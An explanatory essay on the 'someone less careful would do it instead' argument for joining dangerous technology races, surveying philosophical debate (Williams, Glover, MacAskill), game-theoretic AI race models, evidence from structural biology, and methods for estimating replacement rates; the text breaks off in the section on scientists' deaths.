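# Whether abstaining from a technology race leaves the field to less careful actors

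## The argument that someone less careful will do it instead

People who work on dangerous technologies often defend the work by saying that someone else would do it in their place. A chemist joins a weapons laboratory because a keener chemist wants the same post, an arms dealer sells because other dealers would, and the AI company Anthropic has used a version of the argument to justify building systems it considers dangerous. Philosophers call this reasoning replaceability or, less kindly, the arms dealer's defence. It rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise. It is an argument against abstention, which means declining to enter a field, leaving it, or holding back a result or product while others remain free to go on. Abstention therefore differs from a treaty or a ban, which would bind the others too.

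The full argument has three premises:

- Others will do the work anyway.
- Those others will be less careful.
- Taking part does not itself speed up the race or make it more dangerous.

The argument amounts to an excuse if others will do the work just as carefully, because abstaining then changes nothing. But if they will be less careful, abstaining makes things worse, and the argument becomes a reason to take part, perhaps even a duty. People switch between these two versions, though an arms dealer usually has grounds only for the excuse. All three premises are factual claims that can be true to a greater or lesser degree. The argument also makes a moral assumption, that comparing the outcomes settles what a person ought to do.

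### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known attack on that assumption comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. Williams tests utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, by imagining a chemist called George. George has just finished a doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He made the offer partly because that other man alarms him.

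Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who stumbles on an execution in a South American town. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the rest go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though not obviously so.

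Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to shoot, but it would not make him shoot, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Under negative responsibility, the plans of the worst people within reach help determine what everyone else must do. George would have to give up a conviction on which he may have built his life because another man's enthusiasm had changed the utilitarian calculation. Williams called such a demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", where integrity means that a person's actions flow from their own deepest commitments.

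In Williams's story, someone more zealous will certainly take the job if George refuses it, as the older chemist predicts. Williams's objection holds even if the laboratory does more harm without George. But the objection is about persons, and it is unclear how far it applies to a government or a company, whose commitments are of a different kind.

### Glover's side effects

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) instead accepted that consequences decide the matter and asked whether the excuse still holds when all of them are counted. His main example is also a scientist working on chemical weapons, who agrees that the country would do better without the research and adds, correctly, that someone else would do it. Glover saw that such an excuse would justify almost anything, because somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or a torturer.

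Glover first separated making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that where harm builds up by degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. This principle of divisibility applies to people who excuse their part in a project by pointing to its size, but not to the weapons scientist, because if a replacement does exactly the same work, the total harm is unchanged.

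Glover also rejected the common reply, "what if everyone did that?" He argued that a fair description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would do the work if the scientist refused. Once that fact is included, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about the single act. Versions of the test that ignore how others will behave can lead to disaster, since a state in a balance of terror might reason that all states should disarm, disarm alone, and be destroyed.

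Glover thought side effects were a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down the post may find useful research to do instead, which the rival candidate, who was not choosing work for its usefulness, might not have done. Taking the post also raises the standing of the research it involves among colleagues, while refusing on principle lowers it a little and leaves the scientist free to campaign against that research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the post meaning to work as slowly as possible without getting fired has to keep up a deception for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of the scientist's life.

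These considerations usually count against taking the job, but Glover did not think they always would. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do least harm by accepting. Glover had little patience with anyone who would refuse even then for the sake of their own moral purity, since other people would probably suffer as a result.

### Replaceability as career advice

Almost forty years later, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) applied the same reasoning to graduates choosing a profession. In its example, Sophie could save ten lives a week in a job with a charity, but many people want such jobs, and whoever took hers would save perhaps nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. The same calculation applies to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, the emissions that matter are hers minus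 those of the engineer the company would have hired instead. Because she cares about the climate and the typical applicant does not, that difference may well be zero or negative. If she gives away much of her salary, some people benefit and nobody is worse off.

MacAskill attached conditions to the argument. It is most straightforward when the participant does no more harm than the replacement would. Often the participant also changes who gets hurt, as a wheat speculator does, and then the harm must at least be a side effect and not the means to the good result. He excluded work such as contract killing altogether. He did not dispute Williams's verdict on George, but he held that integrity counts against a job only for someone who already has a deep commitment against it that does not rest on a mistake.

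His strongest example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler reduced the harm by doing the job badly, as Glover's chemist hoped to do by working slowly. Someone who must match the best competitors to stay in the field can't do this, and needs another way to be more careful than them.

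Comparing George with a single replacement is also too simple. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, pointed out that one replacement leads to another, because the person who takes one post leaves or forgoes another. If George accepts, the zealous chemist looks for work elsewhere, possibly in another weapons laboratory.

Advice in this tradition has since grown more cautious. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, called its own early account misleadingly simple, including its use as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Its longer article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, advises against seriously harmful work in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect someone to replace them. One reason is that when an option's estimated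 benefits look unusually large, chance has probably inflated the estimate, and people who stand to gain money, influence or status from a job have a motive not to check. Companies that invoke replaceability nearly always stand to gain in these ways.

### The complicity objection

Some critics think that looking only at the difference a person makes overlooks what is wrong with taking part. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally join in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does, even if their own contribution made no difference. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, discusses Kutz's example of the airmen who bombed Dresden. One airman's presence may not have changed the number of dead, but an airman who therefore felt no concern about the raid would strike most people as morally defective. Likewise, George would be part of the weapons project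 only if he joined it, even if the laboratory's output were the same either way.

The reply is that complicity can be worth incurring to prevent something worse. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, accepts that arms dealers must answer for their own sales in a way that they need not answer for other people's. He also accepts that preventing other people's sales could in principle justify making one's own, but only for a dealer who sells in order to prevent them. Most dealers sell for the money, which is why the defence sounds so lame from them. MacAskill answers that if everyone the work threatens would, knowing the facts, ask the more careful person to take the post, it is hard to object on their behalf.

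Gardner's condition gives outsiders something to check. Someone who takes part only to keep a worse actor out should be willing to stop once no worse actor is waiting. Both replies still depend on the factual premises that someone else is really ready to do the work and would do it worse.

### The break-even condition

Two numbers measure how readily others would take over the work and how much more harm they would do. The replacement rate, r, is the share of the forgone work that others do because the abstainer does not. It ranges from 0, when none of that work gets done, to 1, when others do all of it. The care gap is how much more harm a unit of the work would do, on average, if the replacement did it instead of the abstainer.

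Let h1 be the expected harm if the actor takes part, and h2 the expected harm if a replacement does all of the same work. Taking part leads to harm of h1. Abstaining leads to harm of r × h2, because only a share r of the work still gets done. The change that abstaining makes is therefore

r × h2 − h1

and abstaining reduces expected harm only when this is negative, which means when

r < h1/h2.

Abstaining reduces expected harm only if others would do less than a fraction h1/h2 of the forgone work. This break-even replacement rate is 1/2 if the replacement is twice as harmful, and 1/1.1, or about 91%, if it is 10% more harmful. The last column below shows how much abstaining changes expected harm, as a percentage of h1, if others would do 80% of the work.

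| Care gap | Break-even replacement rate | Change in harm at r = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more harmful | 91% | 12% less |
| 50% more harmful | 67% | 20% more |
| Twice as harmful | 50% | 60% more |
| Ten times as harmful | 10% | 700% more |

So the case for taking part can hold without certain replacement if the rivals are reckless enough. But an actor who is only slightly more careful than the rivals has to show that they would do nearly all of the work in its place. If the replacement would be at least as careful, abstaining cannot raise expected harm. Williams assumed that George would certainly be replaced (r = 1), so the older chemist's conclusion followed if the other man was even slightly more zealous than George.

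Todd's chain of replacements changes the inputs. Suppose the zealous chemist would do twice as much harm as George in the post but, if George took it, would add half as much harm as George somewhere else. If George accepts, the total harm is then 1.5 units instead of 1, and the break-even rate rises from 50% to 75%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out delay, which is how much later a capability arrives because someone abstained. Even full replacement can take a while, and although later harm is not always smaller, a delay can allow time for defences or rules. Abstaining may therefore do some good even if others fully replace the abstainer. If a replacement would be twice as harmful, but a few years of preparation would cut that harm by a quarter, h2 falls from 2 to 1.5 and the break-even rate rises to 67%.

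The formula also assumes that taking part does not change the rivals' behaviour and so does not worsen the race. A new entrant may cause the others to hurry and skip tests, in which case h1 should include the extra harm they do. If a participant leaves, the others may slow down, or the worst of them may come to dominate. Researchers use formal race models to try to work out which will happen. Glover had a less formal idea of spirals, in which the number of people doing something influences how many more will join them, as in a run on a currency. He warned that people usually cannot tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will develop.

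Abstaining gives up the influence of an insider, who may be able to blow the whistle or improve how others work. But insiders change too. MacAskill listed corruption by one's colleagues among the objections to his own proposal, and suggested that people bind themselves in advance by public declaration or even by a legal deed.

Leaving also sends a signal. Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Williams doubted that precedent mattered in George's case, since George held no public position and other people had probably made up their minds, but he noted that the effect depends on how public the act is and on the standing of the person who performs it. 80,000 Hours likewise expects the signal from taking a harmful job to be strongest when the choice is unusual and the person has a large platform. An unknown chemist can therefore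 mostly ignore the signal, but it matters for a famous physicist, a superpower or the leading company in a field. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for these prominent actors, because a rival may follow their example or take advantage of their refusal.

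## What race models predict when one competitor leaves

Race models are small games meant to capture how the other competitors react when one leaves, which the break-even formula omits. Each competitor chooses how much caution to give up for speed, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Solving the game again without one competitor shows whether the others would slow down.

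### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model uses five symbols:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- μ (mu) is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, skipping precautions gains a team a lot of ground.
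- s is a team's level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Teams therefore don't care whose AI works when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1.

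Some team always wins in the model, and only the winner's precautions matter. The model therefore assumes the first premise of the replaceability argument, that others will do the work anyway. One team's exit can change only who builds the AI and how carefully.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n, when

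s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower s because each team is less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

If everyone knows everything, the top team wins, and its level of precautions, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake, the second team would have to take precautions Δ below the leader's, for a payoff of s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest level of precautions the leader can take without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

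Here is the probability of disaster with three teams and with two, when μ = 1:

| What teams know | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = ½ | Two teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Own capability | 75% | 67% | 63% | 56% |
| All capabilities | 75% | 67% | 53% | 42% |

Removing one team lowers the risk in every row of the table, but it can raise the risk under other assumptions. If skill matters more (μ = 3, with e = ½) and teams know only their own capability, the risk rises from 7.4% with three teams to 8.3% with two. Only weak teams gamble in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

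The table also shows that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a result Armstrong and colleagues considered surprising. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

### It matters which team leaves

The table compares a random field of three with a random field of two, but a real exit removes a particular team. Suppose that e = ½ and the three teams' capabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, all of which every team knows. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it sets s = 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%.

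If the second team leaves, the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can choose total safety and still win, and the risk falls to zero. If the third team leaves, nothing changes. If the leader leaves, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead, sets s = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

The three teams in this example have the same values, and the leader is the careful one only because its lead lets it take precautions without falling behind. The leader's exit isn't always harmful. If the teams' capabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its departure would cut the risk from 80% to zero, because the second team would then be far ahead of the third.

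Suppose that one team out of three always chooses total safety on principle, in the version where nobody knows any capabilities and e = μ = 1. If we solve the game again, the principled team wins only about 4% of the time. The other two hardly need to worry about it, so they choose s = 0.48, almost the same as the 0.5 they would choose without it. The risk of disaster is 49.9% if the principled team takes part and 50% if it doesn't, because it almost never wins. A careful team's participation does little good unless the team is far enough ahead to win while being careful.

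### When competitors differ in care

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets the players differ in how much they want to win compared with how much they fear a catastrophe. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

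In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players are equally loose, because a player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. Their shared level of care depends only on the preferences of the most reckless player. So the players' values may differ a lot while the care gap in their behaviour is zero. This is a problem for a company that says its rivals are less careful but that it must keep up with them.

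A cautious player's departure does not by itself reduce caution, because the most reckless player sets the level, but it can change the pressure to loosen restrictions. With fewer players, loosening them a little is more likely to decide who wins. Going from three players to two therefore increases that pressure if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears catastrophe, and reduces it otherwise. If the most reckless player leaves, the next most reckless sets the level of caution.

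Polborn later reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed and the risk rises. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the AI they are building has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the replaceability argument again, and although each firm is right about the others, together they produce an outcome that all of them would like to avoid.

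### When a rival is close behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. Each state can see how far along the other is.

In this model, the effect of a close race depends on enmity. A state that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, waits. If it catches up, the danger grows because it then has a reason to race. But a bitter rival that is only a little behind will risk deploying hastily, since that is its only chance to win, and it becomes more cautious if it draws level. A leader that pauses and lets its rival catch up could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous.

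Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always used the strongest version they had if each attempt carried less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither state did so in the safest equilibrium. A modest safety improvement could therefore lead both states to use a technology they would otherwise have left unused. This matters for people who stay in a race to make the technology safer, although large enough improvements do reduce the risk.

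### When rivals match each other's restraint

In the models so far, nobody can promise to slow down if the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of conditional behaviour using a repeated game. In each round, companies choose whether to follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster and brings in a larger share of the market. Some companies always follow the precautions, some never do, and some follow them conditionally.

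*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race between two companies that each either always take precautions or never do. A company that never takes them risks losing everything. If the chance of that loss is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, and if it is above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both outcomes are stable. The game probably overstates the benefit of restraint, because only the company that took the risk bears the loss. If a disaster hit everyone, a company would gain less by being safe alone. When people played the game, falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option.

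*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each firm can stop permanently. If the risk is low compared with the profits, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither races past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. Both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

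Seeing a rival's restraint helps here because a competitor can then return it. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, teams may instead know a rival's strength before choosing, which hurts because it can tempt them to take more risk.

The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets the firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whether they race depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of its examples, firms always race if the danger is below 0.5 on the model's scale, and racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium if the danger is above 1. Between these values, firms may either race or hold back together. At 0.9, a leader that slowed down temporarily while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm keep racing. Long delays before a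 firm reveals what it has built make mutual restraint harder to sustain, which is also a problem for conditional pauses by AI companies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of one company's restraint. With three labs, each puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. With only two labs, each would put in 11%, and the probability would be 53%. If instead one of the three labs almost stopped this research, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability would be 57%. If all three restricted it that much, the probability would be 6%.

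Most of the fall from 75% to 57% comes from removing the restrained lab's own danger. Every lab in this model adds danger, so the probability would fall to about 61% even if the others didn't react. This assumption makes abstaining look better than the earlier one, that only the winner's precautions matter. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize for winning were smaller compared with what a lab is worth anyway, the others would speed up slightly in response to a small cut by one lab. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more informative than the levels.

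### Does competition lower quality? Evidence from structural biology

All these models assume that competitors cut corners under pressure. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) tested this on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how finely the experiment resolved it. The records also show when separate teams were working on the same protein at the same time, and Hill and Stein counted each such overlap as a priority race.

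They couldn't just compare races with other projects, since scientists choose what to compete over. Instead they used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would get, and called this its potential. Compared with projects at the 10th percentile of potential, those at the 90th were:

- 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to end up in a priority race
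- finished more than two months faster
- about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Work on important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the results, but structural genomics researchers offered a better check. They have government funding to solve a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. About 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other researchers' structures. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should have fallen just as much in their work on high-potential proteins, but it fell less. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

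This is good evidence that rivalry makes people less careful, even when losing isn't ruinous. In another study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to publication got 21% fewer citations, so they kept most of the reward. But a poor protein structure is a mild harm that later teams usually repaired, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. The first study also compares more competitive projects with less competitive ones, so it doesn't show what the remaining teams do when one drops out.

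### Is it a race at all?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people use the word "race" too easily. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that Edison, Ford and Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but their country didn't come to rule the world, other companies caught up, and every developed country now has all three technologies. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, but he thinks most technologies are more like the stealth bomber, where the country that comes second has slightly worse planes for a while.

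Alexander allows two exceptions for AI. One is a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. The other is a world in which unaligned AI could destroy humanity and some developers know how to prevent it. He would then want those developers to win the race, though he would prefer everyone to adopt their solution. He objects to people who dismiss the dangers by calling AI just another technology, and then insist that safety must wait because losing the race would be a disaster.

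But his examples are mostly about the balance of power between countries, and companies may race even when countries have little reason to, since Edison and Ford did win something. The structural biologists also cut corners, though their race was far from winner-takes-all. So competitors may be careless even when they could survive coming second.

Race models suggest that the pressure to race is weaker when being first matters less. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Making the contest half as sensitive to timing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and making the prize independent of timing lowers it to 12%. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, and that a race to the bottom starts when moving first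 brings an advantage.

If a field isn't a race, a reckless company that arrives first doesn't shut the others out, so the argument for taking part to keep a worse actor from winning mostly disappears. An abstainer can also come back later without losing everything. But others may still do the work it gives up, and do it badly. Each producer's care then affects its own share of the harm, so the effect of abstaining depends on how much of the abstainer's work the others would take over.

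## How replacement is estimated

Nobody can observe a replacement rate directly. If an oil company shuts a well in New Mexico, producers elsewhere may pump an extra half barrel for each barrel lost, but nobody could distinguish that half barrel from the rest of the world's oil. Researchers therefore infer the rate from prices, or by comparing places or fields that changed with ones that didn't. They also look at how close the runner-up was to making the same discovery, study what happens after a leading scientist dies, or reconstruct individual cases with experts' help.

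### Supply and demand

When a supplier leaves a market, the price rises. Other suppliers then produce more, replacing part of the missing output, and customers buy less.

Economists describe both responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage by which other suppliers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, written here as a positive number. Suppose a supplier with 1% of the market leaves and the price rises by p percent. The others produce Es × p percent more, and buyers buy Ed × p percent less. The market balances again when the two adjustments together cover the missing 1%:

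Es × p + Ed × p = 1

The price therefore rises by 1/(Es + Ed) percent. The other suppliers' extra output is Es times that, so the share they replace is

r = Es/(Es + Ed).

When a market of 1,000 units loses a supplier of 10, the replacement rate depends on the elasticities of supply (Es) and demand (Ed). If Es is 2 and Ed is 0.5, the price rises by 0.4%, the other suppliers add 8 units and buyers do without 2, so the replacement rate is 80%. If Es is 0.2 and Ed is 0.8, the price rises by 1%, the others add only 2 units and the rate is 20%. This calculation holds only for small exits. When a supplier with half the market leaves, far fewer rivals are left to respond, and the price may move well outside the range where anyone has measured the elasticities.

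The same reasoning applies to jobs, with pay as the price. If many chemists would take a post in a weapons laboratory for slightly more money, the elasticity of supply (Es) is high and George's refusal changes little. His refusal matters more if the laboratory has a fixed budget and hires fewer people when pay goes up.

Prest, Fell and colleagues derived this formula for oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (2023). Economists call replacement in the oil market "market leakage". If the two elasticities are equal, leakage is 50%. Supporters of American drilling have sometimes argued that it is 100%, so that leaving oil in the ground achieves nothing. That would require either that buyers ignore the price completely or that other producers be willing to supply any amount at the current price, and Prest and colleagues considered both implausible.

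The method needs good estimates of both elasticities for the whole market over a long enough period. Oil trades worldwide, so an American supply elasticity is the wrong one, especially because shale producers respond to prices more than most. Short-run elasticities are often close to zero because people haven't had time to adjust. An analysis published by Greenpeace (2025) cites research on electricity users in Illinois, whose response to a price change was three times as large over two years as over six months. If Es is 0.5 and Ed triples from 0.25 to 0.75, the replacement rate falls from 67% to 40%. But suppliers adjust over time too, for instance by opening new fields, so the long-run rate can also be higher than the short-run one.

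Estimates of the elasticities vary a lot because lasting price changes unrelated to the buyers' own behaviour are rare. Prest and colleagues suggested that panels of experts should agree on which estimates to use and update them as the market changes. Electric cars, for example, make it easier for drivers to stop buying petrol. The formula also assumes that the supplier would otherwise have kept producing. If a well was about to shut anyway, closing it has no effect, whatever the elasticities.

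A replacement rate can also depend heavily on the period it covers. The Hotelling model, a standard theory of exhaustible resources, illustrates this, although Prest and colleagues thought the evidence for it was weak. In the model, producers eventually extract all of a fixed stock, so a higher price can make the other producers pump sooner but not pump more. Replacement then occurs in the short run but not in the long run.

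Supply-and-demand analysis works best for goods that are much the same from any seller, such as oil or rifles. Scientific results are harder to treat this way because they often have no price, and once one team has published a discovery, everyone can use it.

### Comparing those who stopped with those who didn't

Difference-in-differences is a way to estimate the effect of an event without knowing any prices. Suppose a country restricts a line of research and its output falls from 100 papers a year to 90. The restriction seems to have cost 10 papers. But if output in a similar country without restrictions grew from 100 to 120 over the same period, the first country's output would probably have grown too. The estimate is the change in one minus the change in the other:

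(90 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −30.

The restriction therefore reduced output by about 30 papers a year, provided that output in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether output in the two countries moved in parallel for several years before the restriction.

Replacement can make the comparison overstate the loss. Suppose both countries would have stayed at 100 papers, but the restriction moved 10 papers' worth of research from one to the other. The totals are now 90 and 110, so the method gives a loss of 20, even though the world has lost nothing. The 10 papers are counted once as a loss in the first country and again as growth in the second, which is wrongly treated as growth that would have happened anyway.

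One solution is to compare the whole field, in all countries, with a similar field that nobody restricted. Researchers can also estimate the replacement rate by using the unrestricted field to work out how much each country would have produced without the restriction. If the restricted country produces 10 papers fewer than expected and the others produce 8 more than expected, the rate is 80%. The comparison fails if scientists who left the restricted field moved into the unrestricted one. Economists have compared fields to study the American limits on stem cell funding from 2001 to 2009.

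When no single country or field is similar enough, researchers may build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several unaffected cases. For example, 60% of one country's output plus 40% of another's might closely match the restricted country's output before the restriction. Researchers assume the match would have continued without the restriction, so they take any later gap as their estimate of its effect.

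To judge whether the gap between the restricted country and its synthetic control could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each unaffected country as if it had been the restricted one. With only four unaffected countries, this test is weak, because the restricted country would show the largest of the five gaps one time in five even if the restriction did nothing. Synthetic controls therefore need long records and many unaffected cases. They are poorly suited to a technology that only two or three countries or companies can produce, all of which watch one another closely.

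### The runner-up gap

To judge more directly whether someone else would have made a discovery, historians of science can find out who came second. The runner-up gap is the time between the first actor to reach a result and the next one able to reach it independently. To measure it, researchers need dated evidence of what each team knew, such as notebooks, letters or patent applications, and some assurance that the second team didn't learn from the first.

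In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They collected them from scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, which also gives its own examples. Two scientists independently predicted Neptune's existence in 1846. In three other cases, different people made the same discovery within about a month of each other: how to liquefy oxygen, how to produce aluminium by electrolysis and how carbon atoms are arranged in space.

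Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds that enough researchers must also be paying attention to the problem. If this is right, abstaining usually delays a discovery a little but does not prevent it.

The trouble with such lists is that they leave out discoveries that nobody repeated. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they show that simultaneous discovery is possible but not how often it happens. For that, researchers need a sample that includes the discoveries made only once. Clancy collected several:

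- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.
- In Hill and Stein's data on protein structures, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
- The US patent office ruled on only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. Even if all of them involved genuine simultaneous invention, that was about 0.02% of successful patent applications.

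Simultaneous discovery is therefore rare, but an abstainer also needs to know whether someone else would make the discovery later. Clancy estimated this by assuming that the chance of discovery is the same every year. If the annual chance is 2% to 3%, the chance that someone else makes the discovery within 20 years is 33% to 46%. The table below uses the same method to give this chance for other periods and annual probabilities.

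| Chance of discovery each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99% |

An estimate of how likely someone else is to make a discovery means little without a deadline. At 10% a year, the chance is about 41% within five years and 88% within 20. Treating the yearly chance as constant is a guess, since it may rise as scientists learn more about the surrounding field, or fall if they lose interest in it.

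The chance that someone else would make a discovery also depends on how important it looks in advance. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy thinks the main ideas in science have plenty of potential discoverers, while the details often depend on one person or team. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Most of the dangerous technologies that governments and companies openly compete to build look important in advance, so the average for all papers would understate their replacement rate.

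Even a complete sample is seriously biased, because other scientists usually stop looking for a discovery once it is public. A runner-up who was two months behind may leave a record, but one who was ten years behind never finishes, so the recorded gaps between discoverers are too short on average.

Wars give historians a rare chance to see what happens when news of discoveries doesn't get through. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85% less than before, and the two sides' papers became less similar in subject each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians did a lot of work that their American colleagues hadn't done. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before getting help from a Soviet mathematician whose colleagues had studied such problems at length.

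Two scientific communities can work for decades without making all the same discoveries. But the communities in these cases also chose different problems, and some important results may have passed between them anyway. The cases show that replacement can be slow, but they don't give a rate that would apply to two teams racing towards the same goal.

### When a leading scientist dies

People usually have a reason for leaving a field, and that reason may affect everyone else in it. If a scientist leaves because the field has run out of good ideas, the field's output would probably have fallen even if they had stayed. A sudden death avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the field's prospects. Researchers can also use the scientist's years of publications to measure their contribution.

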